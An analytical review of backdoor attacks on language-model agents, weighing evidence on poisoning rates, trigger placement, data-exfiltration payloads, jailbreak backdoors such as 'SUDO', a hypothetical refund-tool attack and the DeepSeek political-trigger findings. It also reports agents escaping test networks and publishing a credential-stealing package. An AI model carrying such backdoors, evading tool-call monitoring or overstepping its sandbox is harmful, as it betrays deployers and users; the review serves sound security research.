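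The other demonstration, by the security company ProjectDiscovery, is the most developed one from industry, according to Haryati and Zychlinski's *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026). ProjectDiscovery fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters for less than $50. When a trigger phrase appeared in the user's input, the model made OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, download and run a script that sent a project's stored credentials to the attacker. The backdoor reportedly activated 100% of the time with the trigger and never without it. Haryati and Zychlinski do not say how many trials were run, and perfect scores from ten trials would be much weaker evidence than perfect scores from a thousand.

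Both demonstrations show that a small team can cheaply plant a working backdoor and use it through an existing harness, but they provide little evidence of how reliably such a backdoor fires.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The most serious doubt about the high success rates comes from an experiment by Syros and colleagues with triggers in tool results. They varied the amount of poisoned data and compared success rates on familiar tasks and in the five unfamiliar repositories.

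At poisoning rates of 10% or less, the backdoor fired in some of the familiar tests but never in the unfamiliar repositories. This comparison used one payload, which records the user's commands and sends them to the attacker. Across all three payloads and both model sizes, the average success rate in the unfamiliar repositories ranged from 32.7% to 63.4% at 25% poisoning and from 84.1% to 94.8% at 50%. On familiar tasks, it was at least 85.9% at both poisoning rates.

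These percentages overstate the share of poisoned examples in the training mixture. Syros and colleagues express the poisoning rate relative to the clean data, without counting the clean copy paired with each poisoned trajectory. The poisoned share of the whole mixture is

$$p_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\rho}{1 + 2\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the stated poisoning rate. A rate of 50% therefore means that a quarter of the examples are poisoned, and a rate of 10% means about 8%. In absolute terms, though, the numbers are large. With about 2,400 clean tasks, a rate of 10% is about 240 poisoned trajectories, which is nearly five times as many as the most that Yang and colleagues used.

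Differences between the tests may explain much of this gap. Yang and colleagues trained and tested their agents in the same simulated shop, on requests for the same kind of product. Wang and colleagues took their test cases from the same dataset as their training examples. Both tests used what Syros and colleagues call familiar tasks, and success on familiar tasks poorly predicted success on other tasks.

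The tests on unfamiliar tasks better represent an attack through a published model, because the backdoor has to work on whatever tasks users bring. They matter less when an attacker poisons a company's shopping agent, which will keep doing the work it was trained for.

A trigger in the request may also transfer better to new settings than one in a tool result. The request always comes near the start of the conversation and in the same format, whereas a trigger in a tool result can appear at any step, surrounded by any amount of code. Repeating Syros and colleagues' experiment with the trigger in the request would show whether this difference matters.

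### Results with the trigger somewhere else

Some recent figures on agent backdoors don't measure triggers in the user's request. In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared seven attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, use websites or control a vehicle. They classify each attack by whether the trigger enters through the agent's planning, memory or tools. In the planning attacks, the trigger is in the plan that the agent produces before acting, not in the user's request.

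Their abstract reports "trigger persistence" in 43.58% of planning attacks on GPT models. The same number appears later in the paper as an average attack success rate, although "trigger persistence" sounds like the share of triggers that survive from one step to the next. The average covers just six results, all for one attack, BadChain, on GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini in three of the four tasks. It leaves out the website task, where the attack had a 0% success rate on the only GPT model tested. Including that result would lower the average to about 37%.

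Feng and colleagues classify BadChain as an attack that needs no access to the model's weights, so the 43.58% figure does not measure how often a rule learned in training takes effect.

In the same study, Feng and colleagues report success rates of only 7% to 27% on five large open models for an attack labelled BadAgent. They put the trigger in the plan and describe no fine-tuning of these models. Low rates would be expected if the models had never learned the backdoor, so these results don't show that newer models resist Wang and colleagues' method.

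Haryati and Zychlinski's own backdoor has no trigger in the request either. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to steal a secret from its environment on the first turn of any conversation in which it has a shell, a tool for running commands on the computer. They tested it in 45 combinations of tool-call format and computer set-up, and it behaved as intended in all of them. It sent out the secret in 25, and in the other 20 it failed quietly or, where it had no shell, did nothing. The original model never attempted the theft in 24 tests.

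The user's words don't affect whether this backdoor fires, because the trigger predicate in the earlier formula depends on the situation $s$ and not on the request $q$. If a user gives the model a shell, their first message, even a greeting, activates the backdoor.

In *SilentCall* (2026), the agent behaves correctly until the system clock reaches a chosen year, and from then on it makes a credential-stealing call alongside its legitimate ones. Haryati and Zychlinski quote a success rate of at least 99.6% for this attack. Together with their own results, this shows that fine-tuning can tie a tool call very reliably to a condition in the agent's surroundings. A phrase in the request may not work as reliably, because users can place it in many different sentences, while the date always appears in much the same form.

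### The incident record

All of these results come from models that the experimenters poisoned themselves. The most careful source on whether real attacks have occurred is Matsuoka's review of public evidence up to 5 August 2026. It concerns a scenario named after Order 66, the *Star Wars* command that turns clone soldiers against their own commanders.

Matsuoka found no publicly documented case in which the full scenario occurred. For it to occur, many agents must carry a dormant malicious rule, and the rule must survive until a trigger reaches them. The agents must then have permission to damage something important, and the owners' efforts to contain the damage and recover must fail.

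That finding is too narrow to show that nobody has ever used an agent backdoor. The scenario involves many agents and mass destruction, so it would not cover an attacker who typed a trigger phrase into one company's agent and stole the company's passwords. Matsuoka also chose sources relevant to parts of the scenario and did not attempt an exhaustive survey.

The review describes real incidents that resemble parts of the chain. The security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, including one that gave an attacker remote access to the computer that loaded it. That attack came from ordinary malicious code hidden in the model file, not from anything the model had learned. Another group of researchers examined 98,380 public "skills", add-ons that give agents new instructions or abilities, and confirmed that 157 were malicious. So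 attackers already use the channels through which a backdoored model would spread.

Agents have also done harm with their tools when nobody had planted a backdoor. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability broke out of their test network and into Hugging Face's production systems. That month, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had published a malicious software package during a test, apparently treating the real internet as part of the exercise. The package ran on 15 real systems and stole credentials from one of them. Matsuoka explicitly distinguishes both cases from backdoor activation.

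The lack of a known case is weaker evidence of safety than it might be for other attacks, because a backdoor and a prompt injection can leave the same record of tool calls. A company that traced a theft to its agent would see the malicious command in its logs. To identify a backdoor, it would also need to have kept the model and the original request, suspect that some words in the request had triggered the command, and test them. If the agent had recently read an email or web page, prompt injection would be the more obvious explanation, and the investigation might well stop there.

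Haryati and Zychlinski (October 2026) discuss three more recent cases in which AI systems on supposedly isolated computers reached the outside world through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Their own backdoor also uses DNS. In two of the cases, the malicious instructions came from a prompt or from code the agent was asked to run. In the third, an OpenAI research agent found the route by itself while working on a task. They write that none of the three cases was caused by a backdoor in the model's weights.

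## What does an attacker gain by typing the trigger as a user?

In an active attack, the attacker enters the trigger as a user of someone else's agent. In the scenario Wang and colleagues describe, the attacker publishes a poisoned model, a company builds an agent on it, and the attacker sends that agent a request containing the secret phrase. If the agent manages the company's servers, the attacker could use it to run hostile programs there, steal data or crash the system.

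For this to work, several things must be true at once:

- The attacker has trained the model or poisoned its training data, and knows the trigger.
- The company has chosen that model and still uses it.
- The attacker knows or guesses this, and can send the agent requests as a customer, an employee or a member of the public.
- The harness offers a tool that can carry out the payload, in the form the model learned to call it.

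The attacker fully controls only the first of these four conditions. In Wang and colleagues' tests, all four were already met, because the researchers trained the model, ran the agent and typed the trigger themselves. Their success rates therefore don't reflect how hard it is to get a company to adopt the model.

Anyone who learns the phrase can use it. Matsuoka notes that someone may discover or reuse a trigger long after the original attacker released the backdoor. The attacker could sell the phrase to someone with access to the right agent, but couldn't stop anyone else who found it from using it.

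Yang and colleagues argue that a trigger known only to the attacker mainly harms the company that deployed the model, while a trigger that is a common phrase can harm the general public. That is true if the attacker steals the company's money, but if the agent can read customer records, the attacker can also harm customers who never typed the trigger.

### Why not simply ask for the harmful action?

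An attacker who can type requests to an agent could just ask it to run the hostile script. If an agent without a backdoor would run it, the backdoor is unnecessary. Wang and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether it would, because they didn't ask a clean model for the payload in plain words. An agent built to run Linux commands for its user might well have run the script.

The usual answer is that the model might refuse a direct request. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and companies add their own rules on matters such as refunds and passwords. An attacker with a backdoor can type the trigger instead of asking for anything forbidden.

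This reply depends on the strength of the agent's refusals. Those of customer-service agents are often weak, and an attacker who can get past them without a backdoor doesn't need one. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tested five widely used models against customers who tried to talk them into concessions they were not entitled to. Success varied a lot with the type of business and the technique, and airline support was the easiest to exploit. According to Arthur's *When the Help Desk Becomes the Attack Surface* (2026), a software company's column that draws on press reports, hackers used a very simple exploit to take over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant, which could reset passwords.

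The trigger also looks harmless in the logs. An investigator can recognise a jailbreak or a false story as an attack, but not a question about delivery times that contains an odd phrase. Such a question may also get past a filter that screens incoming requests.

But the harness can log the agent's tool calls as well as the user's request. Haryati and Zychlinski report that the agents in *SilentCall* never mentioned their credential-stealing calls in their visible replies, but that real-time monitoring of tool calls could catch them. A harmless-looking request therefore helps the attacker most when the company reads only the conversation, or when the payload also looks like normal business activity.

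The agent may have authority that the user lacks. For example, a customer can't open the company's payment system, but the company's support agent can. This explains why an attacker would go through the agent, but not why they would need a backdoor, since a plain request that succeeded would use the same authority.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

Computer security calls this problem with authority the "confused deputy" problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the name with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can execute, and specify a file to receive its debugging output.

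The compiler also kept statistics on how people used it. To let it update these statistics, Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there. It did, so the compiler wrote over the billing records and destroyed them.

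The user had no right to change that file, and the compiler had it only because Tymshare wanted it to keep statistics. Hardy traces the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and the company, which it had no way to keep apart.

Hardy points out that the directory held other sensitive files besides the billing file, so if the compiler rejected suspicious file names, someone would have to update the list whenever the company added another. Banning all writes to the directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare then changed the system so that the compiler could specify whose authority it was using each time it opened a file, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority.

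Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, so a user without a capability for the billing file cannot make the compiler write output there.

A support agent is in much the same position as the compiler, because it takes requests from customers but acts with the company's permissions. The software that executes its tool calls may check only those permissions. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes a recent example found by the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire. Some customer-service chatbots will email a transcript of the chat on request. De Ceukelaire forged an email address to pass as a genuine customer and typed a simple instruction that got a chatbot to send what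 was in effect a phishing email from the company's own address. The work took a few weekends and, along with similar findings, earned over $50,000 in rewards from the companies.

Neither that case nor the one at Tymshare involved a backdoor, and the Tymshare compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. A backdoored agent has the deputy's misplaced authority and also a hidden rule. Hardy mentions a companion problem, Trojan horses, which are programs that abuse the authority their users lend them. A company that deploys a backdoored support agent has both problems, because it has lent its authority to a hostile program that takes requests from strangers.

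### A support agent with a refund tool

Suppose an online shop builds its support agent on a downloaded model. The agent can look up orders and issue refunds of up to $200 without human approval. The shop instructs the model to refund only returned goods, but the refund tool checks only that the call comes from the agent and that the amount is within the limit.

The attacker buys a jacket for $150 and keeps it. If the attacker asks for a refund and admits to keeping the jacket, the agent follows its instructions and refuses. The attacker could lie about having returned it, but the agent might look up the order and find no return.

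With the backdoor, the attacker asks how to wash the jacket and includes the trigger. The model calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount. The call is valid and comes from an authorised agent, so the tool pays $150. The model then answers the question about washing the jacket.

The attack succeeds because the rule about returns exists only as text in the model's instructions. If the refund tool itself checked the warehouse's records, the call would fail whether it came from a backdoor, a jailbreak or a mistake.

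The logs would also soon become a problem for the attacker. Stealing $10,000 at $200 a time would take at least 50 refunds, and each would leave a record of a payment that the customer never asked for. If the trigger were a fixed phrase, the same words would appear in all 50 requests.

This backdoor would be harder to plant than the ones in the experiments. Many of the payloads in those experiments are shell commands, which most coding agents can run. But the shop's programmers chose the name and format of the refund tool, so the attacker would need to know or guess them during training. Syros and colleagues assume that their attacker knows the tools of each target harness, which is reasonable for coding harnesses that anyone can download and inspect, but a much bigger assumption for one shop's private software.

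The tool call would also have to include the attacker's own order number, which is different each time. This seems less of an obstacle, because Liu and Yan's backdoored models could reliably copy an identifier from the request into a tool call.

### An agent on its owner's laptop

A coding agent on a private laptop normally takes requests only from its owner. An outsider who knows the trigger and knows the owner uses the poisoned model may still have no way to enter the phrase. The owner could enter it but would gain no authority, because the agent usually has the owner's permissions.

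Wang and colleagues propose a "passive attack" for agents the attacker can't reach directly. The attacker hides the trigger in something the agent will read, such as a web page.

Who can give the agent tasks matters more than where the machine is. If the laptop's owner has the agent automatically work on every bug report the public submits, any stranger can write its next request. A company's internal agent may be closed to outsiders but open to thousands of employees, any of whom could be the attacker or could have bought the trigger phrase.

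An attacker can also get around the problem by choosing a trigger that a particular victim can't help supplying. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models to produce the attacker's text when the speaker was one particular person. One model did this for 90.2% of recordings of that person and 1.7% of recordings of other speakers. When the models added to the transcript an instruction to transfer $5,000, the agents that received it made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. The attacker in this design picks the victim and needs no access to the agent, but can't decide when the victim speaks or what they ask for.

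### Backdoors that switch off refusals

A fixed payload limits the attacker to a plan made during training. A jailbreak backdoor, which stops the model from refusing requests when triggered, is more flexible because the attacker can decide later what to ask for. It therefore suits an attacker who can type requests.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, planted an early backdoor of this kind through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest annotator who wrote harmful requests ending in "SUDO" and marked the more harmful answer as better. The word comes from a Unix command that runs another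 command with an administrator's powers.

Poisoning just 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to corrupt the reward model, whose accuracy at preferring the safer answer fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Corrupting the language model took about 5%, or roughly 2,100 comparisons in the dataset, which the researchers considered likely to be impractical. Once planted, the backdoor also worked on harmful topics that the poisoned examples had not covered. Adding "SUDO" to requests did not make answers more harmful in a model without the backdoor.

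Later work suggests that planting a backdoor can be easier than this. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed as the models and their training data grew. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. If the pattern also holds for human feedback, the 5% figure would make large datasets look safer than they are.

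Rando and Tramèr have some evidence that the percentage of poisoned data does matter. Training twice on data that was 3% poisoned worked less well than training once on data that was 5% poisoned, although the model saw more poisoned examples in total. But this is a weak test, because the second pass only repeated the same examples.

An attacker who has the weights may not need poisoned data. In *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes*, Chen, Zhang and Pei (2025) injected jailbreak backdoors by model editing, which changes selected weights directly.

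In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) poisoned 200 examples, about 2% of the data, in a newer kind of training where software checks the model's answers to problems in mathematics, science or programming. With the trigger present, their five models gave harmful answers 69% of the time on average, compared with 14% before training. Without the trigger, the models were about as safe as those trained only on clean data. However, the trigger is a long prompt with a rule and worked examples, so it would look much stranger in a support log than an extra word or two. It is also a mild jailbreak even without the backdoor.

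*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) reports a jailbreak backdoor that withstood all seven defences tested. The paper gives its average success rate across eight models as 93.9% in one place and 96.5% in another. The success rate of one older jailbreak backdoor fell from 97.1% to 14.4% after a defence was applied.

These studies measure how often a model produces harmful text, so their success rates may not carry over to an agent's use of tools. A model that has lost its trained refusal to explain how to commit a crime might still follow a shop's rule about returned jackets, because that rule comes from the shop's instructions. Testing a jailbreak backdoor against such business rules would show how useful it is to a dishonest customer.

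### Compared with an ordinary jailbreak

An ordinary jailbreak requires no work before the company deploys its agent, but it can take a lot of work afterwards. Before trying to make a booking agent issue a ticket without payment, researchers at the security company Akamai probed it in four stages to learn its rules, its tools and the format of its payment data. An attacker with a backdoor does most of the work in advance. Training the backdoor into a model can be cheap, since ProjectDiscovery did it for under $50, but persuading companies to use the model may not be.

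Adoption makes a large difference to the odds. To take invented figures, suppose that one company in 100 uses the poisoned model and that the backdoor fires 90% of the time. Against a company chosen in advance, the attacker's chance of success is

$$0.01 \times 0.90 = 0.009$$

or just under 1%. Now suppose that a jailbreak works on only 5% of attempts and the attacker makes 20 of them. If the attempts are independent and nobody blocks the account, the chance that at least one works is

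$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The jailbreak is far better here, even though each attempt usually fails. But if the attacker knows that the company uses the poisoned model, the backdoor has a 90% chance of working on the first try, without a trail of failed attempts. So a backdoor suits an attacker who is willing to target any company that has adopted the model, or who can influence which model a particular company chooses.

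Unlike a backdoor, a jailbreak can work on agents built on models that the attacker had no part in training, including the leading commercial ones. But a company can block a jailbreak once it has seen it, whereas it may not realise that it needs to block a backdoor's innocent-looking trigger phrase.

### Choosing the moment, the target and the wording

An attacker who types the trigger decides when the payload fires. They can wait until more companies have adopted the model, or until a company has given its agent access to something valuable. They can also choose a phrase that ordinary users almost never write, so that users almost never set off the backdoor by accident. An attacker who relies on ordinary users to type the trigger has to choose a phrase that those users do write, and can't stop them from setting off the backdoor too early.

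The attacker can also choose which agent to target, as long as it uses the model and accepts the attacker's requests. They can try the phrase on one company's agent and leave the others alone, so if that company discovers the backdoor, the other companies may not be alerted.

An attacker who types the trigger controls the wording of the request, which makes the backdoor more likely to work. The attacker can put the phrase exactly where it appeared in training and attach it to a similar task, since Syros and colleagues found that a backdoor may fail on tasks unlike those in its training data. Laboratory success rates should therefore be a better guide to this attack than to one that depends on how other people phrase their requests, although the company still decides which instructions and tools the agent has.

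The attacker can also try again. Even at 35%, BadAgent's lowest success rate on the Linux task, at least one of five independent tries would succeed with probability $1 - 0.65^5 \approx 0.88$. Repeating identical words may produce the same failure, but the attacker can keep the trigger and change the rest of the request.

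## How can ordinary users set off a backdoor without knowing it?

An attacker who has no access to an agent can rely on its users to type the trigger. Yang and colleagues see this as the main social difference between backdoors in agents and those in earlier language models. They argue that the earlier kind requires the attacker to type a secret trigger and mainly harms the deployer. An agent's trigger can be a common phrase or goal, such as "buy sneakers", which ordinary users type without knowing that it sets off a backdoor. The resulting attack benefits the attacker and harms the public.

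Yang and colleagues make this argument in a single paragraph. Their experiment shows that a model can learn such a trigger, with success rates of up to 100% on sneaker requests, but it doesn't test who would benefit or be harmed.

### What the attacker gains and loses

When ordinary users type the trigger, the attacker doesn't have to find a company that uses the poisoned model or get a request to its agent. The attack can also reach agents that take requests only from their owners, such as a coding agent on a private laptop. Someone still has to adopt the model, and the harness has to offer the tools that the payload needs.

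In return, the attacker gives up control over when the backdoor fires and on whom. This matters less to a patient attacker. To take invented figures, suppose that a regular user writes the trigger in one request out of 50 and that the backdoor fires on 96% of those requests. If the requests are independent, the chance that it fires at least once in 100 requests is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02 \times 0.96)^{100} \approx 0.86$$

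An attacker who wants personal data from any regular user can wait for someone to set off the backdoor unknowingly, but this method is unreliable for getting a particular person's password by a deadline.

The user also chooses the wording. Yang and colleagues tested their backdoor on shopping requests about sneakers, some real and some written by GPT-3.5. A British customer would probably ask for "trainers", and the results don't show whether that word would set off the backdoor.

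The payload has to benefit the attacker no matter who triggers it, which rules out some attacks that work when the attacker types the trigger phrase. If genuine customers triggered the refund backdoor described earlier, the shop would send the money to them. The sneaker backdoor avoids this problem because every activation steers a sale towards the same brand, but it benefits only an attacker with an interest in that brand's sales. Stolen data is useful to more attackers, but the agent needs a way to send the data out.

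Some of the harm still falls on the deployer. A shop whose agent buys customers the wrong shoes will have to deal with complaints and returns. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, the deployer and the user are the same person.

The public mostly uses general-purpose assistants, so a backdoor that worked only in a specialised shopping agent would reach few people. But when Yang and colleagues added about 3,800 general conversations to the training data, the backdoor still fired on 99% of sneaker requests. This is stronger evidence that a backdoor could reach the public than they claim.

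### Phrases that people write anyway

Researchers had turned common phrases into triggers well before they studied agents. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) wanted to control a model's output on natural text that the attacker never touches. They imagine a company that uses a model to judge whether tweets are positive or negative. If the phrase "Apple iPhone" makes the model answer "positive", the company will wrongly conclude that people love the phone. Ordinary customers write the trigger in their tweets, and the company that reads the results is harmed.

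The researchers tested this by adding 50 poisoned examples to a training set of about 67,000, with the film title "James Bond: No Time to Die" as the trigger. The trained model classified all 100 negative test sentences containing the title as positive. When the poisoned examples shared no words with the title, which makes them harder for a developer to find, the model still misclassified 49%. Its accuracy on other text fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

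*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed that, in models trained to follow written instructions for many tasks, a trigger can also affect tasks the attacker did not poison. After training on 100 mislabelled examples, a model with 3 billion parameters misjudged 92.8% of negative texts containing the trigger phrase, "James Bond", across thirteen unfamiliar tasks. The rate was 55.6% when the poisoned examples were correctly labelled, which made a human checker less likely to reject them. In another experiment, the trigger shortened the model's answers to an average of two characters, compared with 27 for a model without the backdoor. Someone who asked for a summary of an article containing the phrase might get a single letter.

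The closest earlier version of the sneaker argument is in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023). The trigger is a topic, such as any discussion of Joe Biden. When a user brings him up, the model responds as though the user had also told it to describe him negatively. Both the developer and the users are innocent, and the attacker does nothing after supplying the training data. Yan and colleagues argue that this makes the attack worse than a jailbreak, because innocent users greatly outnumber malicious ones.

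Training on 52 poisoned examples, 0.1% of the data, raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40%. With 520 examples, the share rose to 44.5% for Biden and from 6% to 72% for OpenAI, but only from 10% to 32% for abortion. Typing the instruction openly into a clean copy of the model was much less effective, producing negative answers about Biden only 11% of the time.

These results undermine the contrast that Yang and colleagues draw between agents and earlier models. Ordinary users could already trigger a backdoor in a chatbot if the attacker chose a phrase that people use. An agent differs in that its bias can lead straight to a purchase.

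Later researchers have extended the idea beyond particular words. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) uses the term "benign trigger" for a condition that arises in ordinary use and contains nothing suspicious. Its examples include the length or language a user asks for, so a person could set off such a backdoor just by asking for a short answer.

None of the three earlier studies measured how often users would supply the trigger in practice. Wallace et al. and Wan et al. inserted the trigger into existing sentences, and Yan et al. had ChatGPT write the test questions.

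### Trade words and stored personal details

Zhang and Pei give the fullest test of an agent backdoor that ordinary users are meant to set off. They published the attack, Back-Reveal, in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. Its triggers are words specific to a particular trade or situation, which gives the attacker back some control over who sets off the backdoor.

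One trigger combines "OBS", a program for broadcasting video, with "Twitch", a livestreaming site. Suppose a streamer asks why their OBS video stutters on Twitch. The backdoored agent first calls a memory tool that returns the streamer's name, email address and location. It then runs a normal web search while sending those details to the attacker's server in what looks like another search. Then it gives helpful advice about the stuttering. The streamer has no reason to suspect that the question triggered anything, since anyone with that problem would mention both words.

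The paper's main example is a VTuber, a performer who streams as an animated character and often keeps their real identity private. An assistant that has helped with the channel for months may have stored enough personal information to identify the performer. The attacker doesn't need to know which performers will download the model, because the trigger words are ones that streamers use.

Zhang and Pei backdoored three open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They chose triggers for three groups of users: livestreamers, people caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI. The carers' triggers include "donepezil", an Alzheimer's drug, and the students' include the combination of "gradient" and "homework". For each group, the researchers prepared 50 triggers and had GPT-5 generate 2,500 training examples per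 trigger, or 125,000 per group. The method suits an attacker who publishes the model, because one who only contributed data could hardly supply that many examples. Training took about eight hours per model on four high-end graphics processors.

The tests for each configuration used 1,000 queries containing the trigger and 5,000 ordinary queries from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions. The ranges below cover all the models and, for the success rates, also the three groups of users.

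| Words in the trigger | Attack success rate | False activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 4 | 97.2–98.6% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% |

These tests are much larger than BadAgent's, so chance has little effect on the success rates. The backdoored models scored less than 1% lower than the originals on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, so the quality of their answers would not reveal the backdoor.

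Because general instructions seldom mention "OBS" or "Twitch", the false activation rates are of little use for predicting how the model would respond to real streamers, who might often write "OBS" without "Twitch".

An attack counted as successful in these tests if the model produced a tool call to read the user's memory and then one to contact the attacker's server. The researchers ran the calls in an isolated environment with invented personal details. A real harness might ask the user for permission or reject the second call, so the share of triggered requests that leak data could be lower.

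The attack also works only if people download the model, connect it to a store of personal information and let it contact outside servers. Zhang and Pei point out that this setup is common among people who run open models themselves. Without stored personal information, there is little to steal, and a model that searches only offline documents has no obvious way to send anything out.

### How much would leak over a conversation?

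One successful request can leak only what the agent has already stored, so the attacker's server sends back replies that lead the agent to ask for more. Zhang and Pei also trained a separate component to help those replies get past content filters.

The server's replies contain more trade words. If the user continues the conversation, these words can set off the backdoor again, even when the user's next message contains no trigger. After the first turn, the attacker therefore supplies the trigger through the search results.

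Zhang and Pei estimate that about 7.8 of the ten items in a personal profile would leak over five turns. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it in conversations with real people, and they call it an upper bound because it assumes that users answer every follow-up question. To allow for less cooperative users, they introduce $c$, the probability at each turn that the user stays engaged and the trigger remains in the conversation. The estimate falls to 5.2 items when $c$ is 0.75, 2.6 when it is 0.5, and 0.8 when it is 0.25.

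Even these figures are doubtful, because they don't match the formula given for them:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{leaked}] \approx \min\Big(2\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{\text{eff}}^{\,t},\; 10\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of turns, and $p_{\text{eff}}$ is $c$ times the chance that a turn succeeds with a cooperative user. That chance is between 0.79 and 0.86, depending on the filters in place. Each success leaks up to two items. For a fully cooperative user, the formula gives between 5.2 and 6.5 items after five turns, well below 7.8.

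The discrepancy probably comes from counting successes in two different ways. The formula includes only the unbroken run of successes before the first failure. If later turns can still succeed after a failure, the expected total is $2 \times 5 \times 0.79 \approx 7.9$, close to the published figure. The single-turn success rates don't depend on this calculation and are much better supported.

### DeepSeek and politically sensitive words

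In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the trigger. Ordinary words can also change a model's behaviour when there is no sign that anyone meant them to. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reported a possible case in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model released that January.

CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied a description of the customer that had no bearing on the work. Without a description, 19% of the code was vulnerable to attack, compared with 27.2% when the description said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code less secure.

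These words were in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, so the study doesn't directly test triggers in the request. However, a programmer could easily mention the same customer in a request.

The effect is small compared with the planted backdoors, and chance may account for some of it. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of words, giving the model each task five times per combination, so the Tibet figure presumably rests on 250 responses. If the words made no difference, a gap of eight percentage points between two groups of that size would appear about 3% of the time, or three or four times in 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike found several statistically significant effects, and these were concentrated on topics sensitive in China, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. However, the company doesn't mention correcting for the number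 of comparisons.

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a researcher posting as gersonkroiz tried to repeat the result and failed. They tested two of the prominent triggers and a control in several ways and saw no noticeable difference. One test used 20 tasks with five responses each, and another used 282 samples checked by software that looks for known flaws.

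This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike. With 100 responses per condition, a real difference of eight points would usually be hard to tell from chance. In one test, the model's code was judged vulnerable about 85% of the time even without a trigger, which left little room for it to get worse. According to the post itself, CrowdStrike had left out details of its method, and the replication team had no security background.

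Even if the effect is real, no published evidence shows that anyone planted it. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests the cause could be emergent misalignment, in which training for one purpose produces bad behaviour elsewhere. Training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line might have taught it to associate certain groups with negative qualities, which then affected the code it wrote for them.

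Earlier CrowdStrike results fit a broader version of this explanation, in which the model may be reacting to bad associations in general and not only to China's political opponents. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, about 23% of standard responses contained flaws, compared with over 42% when the customer was the Islamic State, which few people anywhere regard favourably.

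The model's refusals look more deliberate than the security flaws in its code. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the model without outside filters, so the refusals must come from its weights. Chinese law requires AI services to avoid certain political content. Unlike a refusal, which the user can see, a security flaw may go unnoticed for years.

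Somebody could have planted the effect even though it is small, since Yan and colleagues planted a bias on abortion that changed only about a fifth of the answers. Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with a clean copy would help, but no such copy is publicly available. CrowdStrike found the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. If the effect is real, a developer could pass it on in training data without knowing it was there.

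## Can an attacker get a victim to enter the trigger?

An attacker who waits for ordinary users to write the trigger can't choose the victim or the moment. Getting a particular person to enter it would give the attacker some control over both. It would also let the attacker reach agents that take requests from only one person, and the payload would run with that person's permissions. For example, an outsider can't send requests to an accountant's private agent, but they can email the accountant a message containing the trigger and hope the accountant pastes it into a request for help replying.

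None of the agent-backdoor experiments described so far tested whether an attacker can get people to enter the trigger, and no direct test seems to be widely known. Zhang and Pei came closest, with a server whose replies prompt follow-up questions, but they only estimated how users would respond. The evidence therefore comes from attacks on models without backdoors, where the attacker also needs to get chosen words into someone else's request.

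### How chosen words get into someone else's request

The victim might copy a prompt from a website or use a template a colleague shared. They might click a link that opens an assistant with the request already filled in, or paste a message someone sent them. A browser extension or other add-on could also insert text without their noticing.

Prefilled links have the best evidence of real use. Many chat assistants accept a request as part of a web address, and some websites use this to offer a "Summarize with AI" button. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these buttons also include an instruction to remember the website as a trusted source, so that the assistant will favour it in later conversations. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses promoting themselves,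 and one sold security products. Free tools generate the buttons, so a website owner only has to install a plugin.

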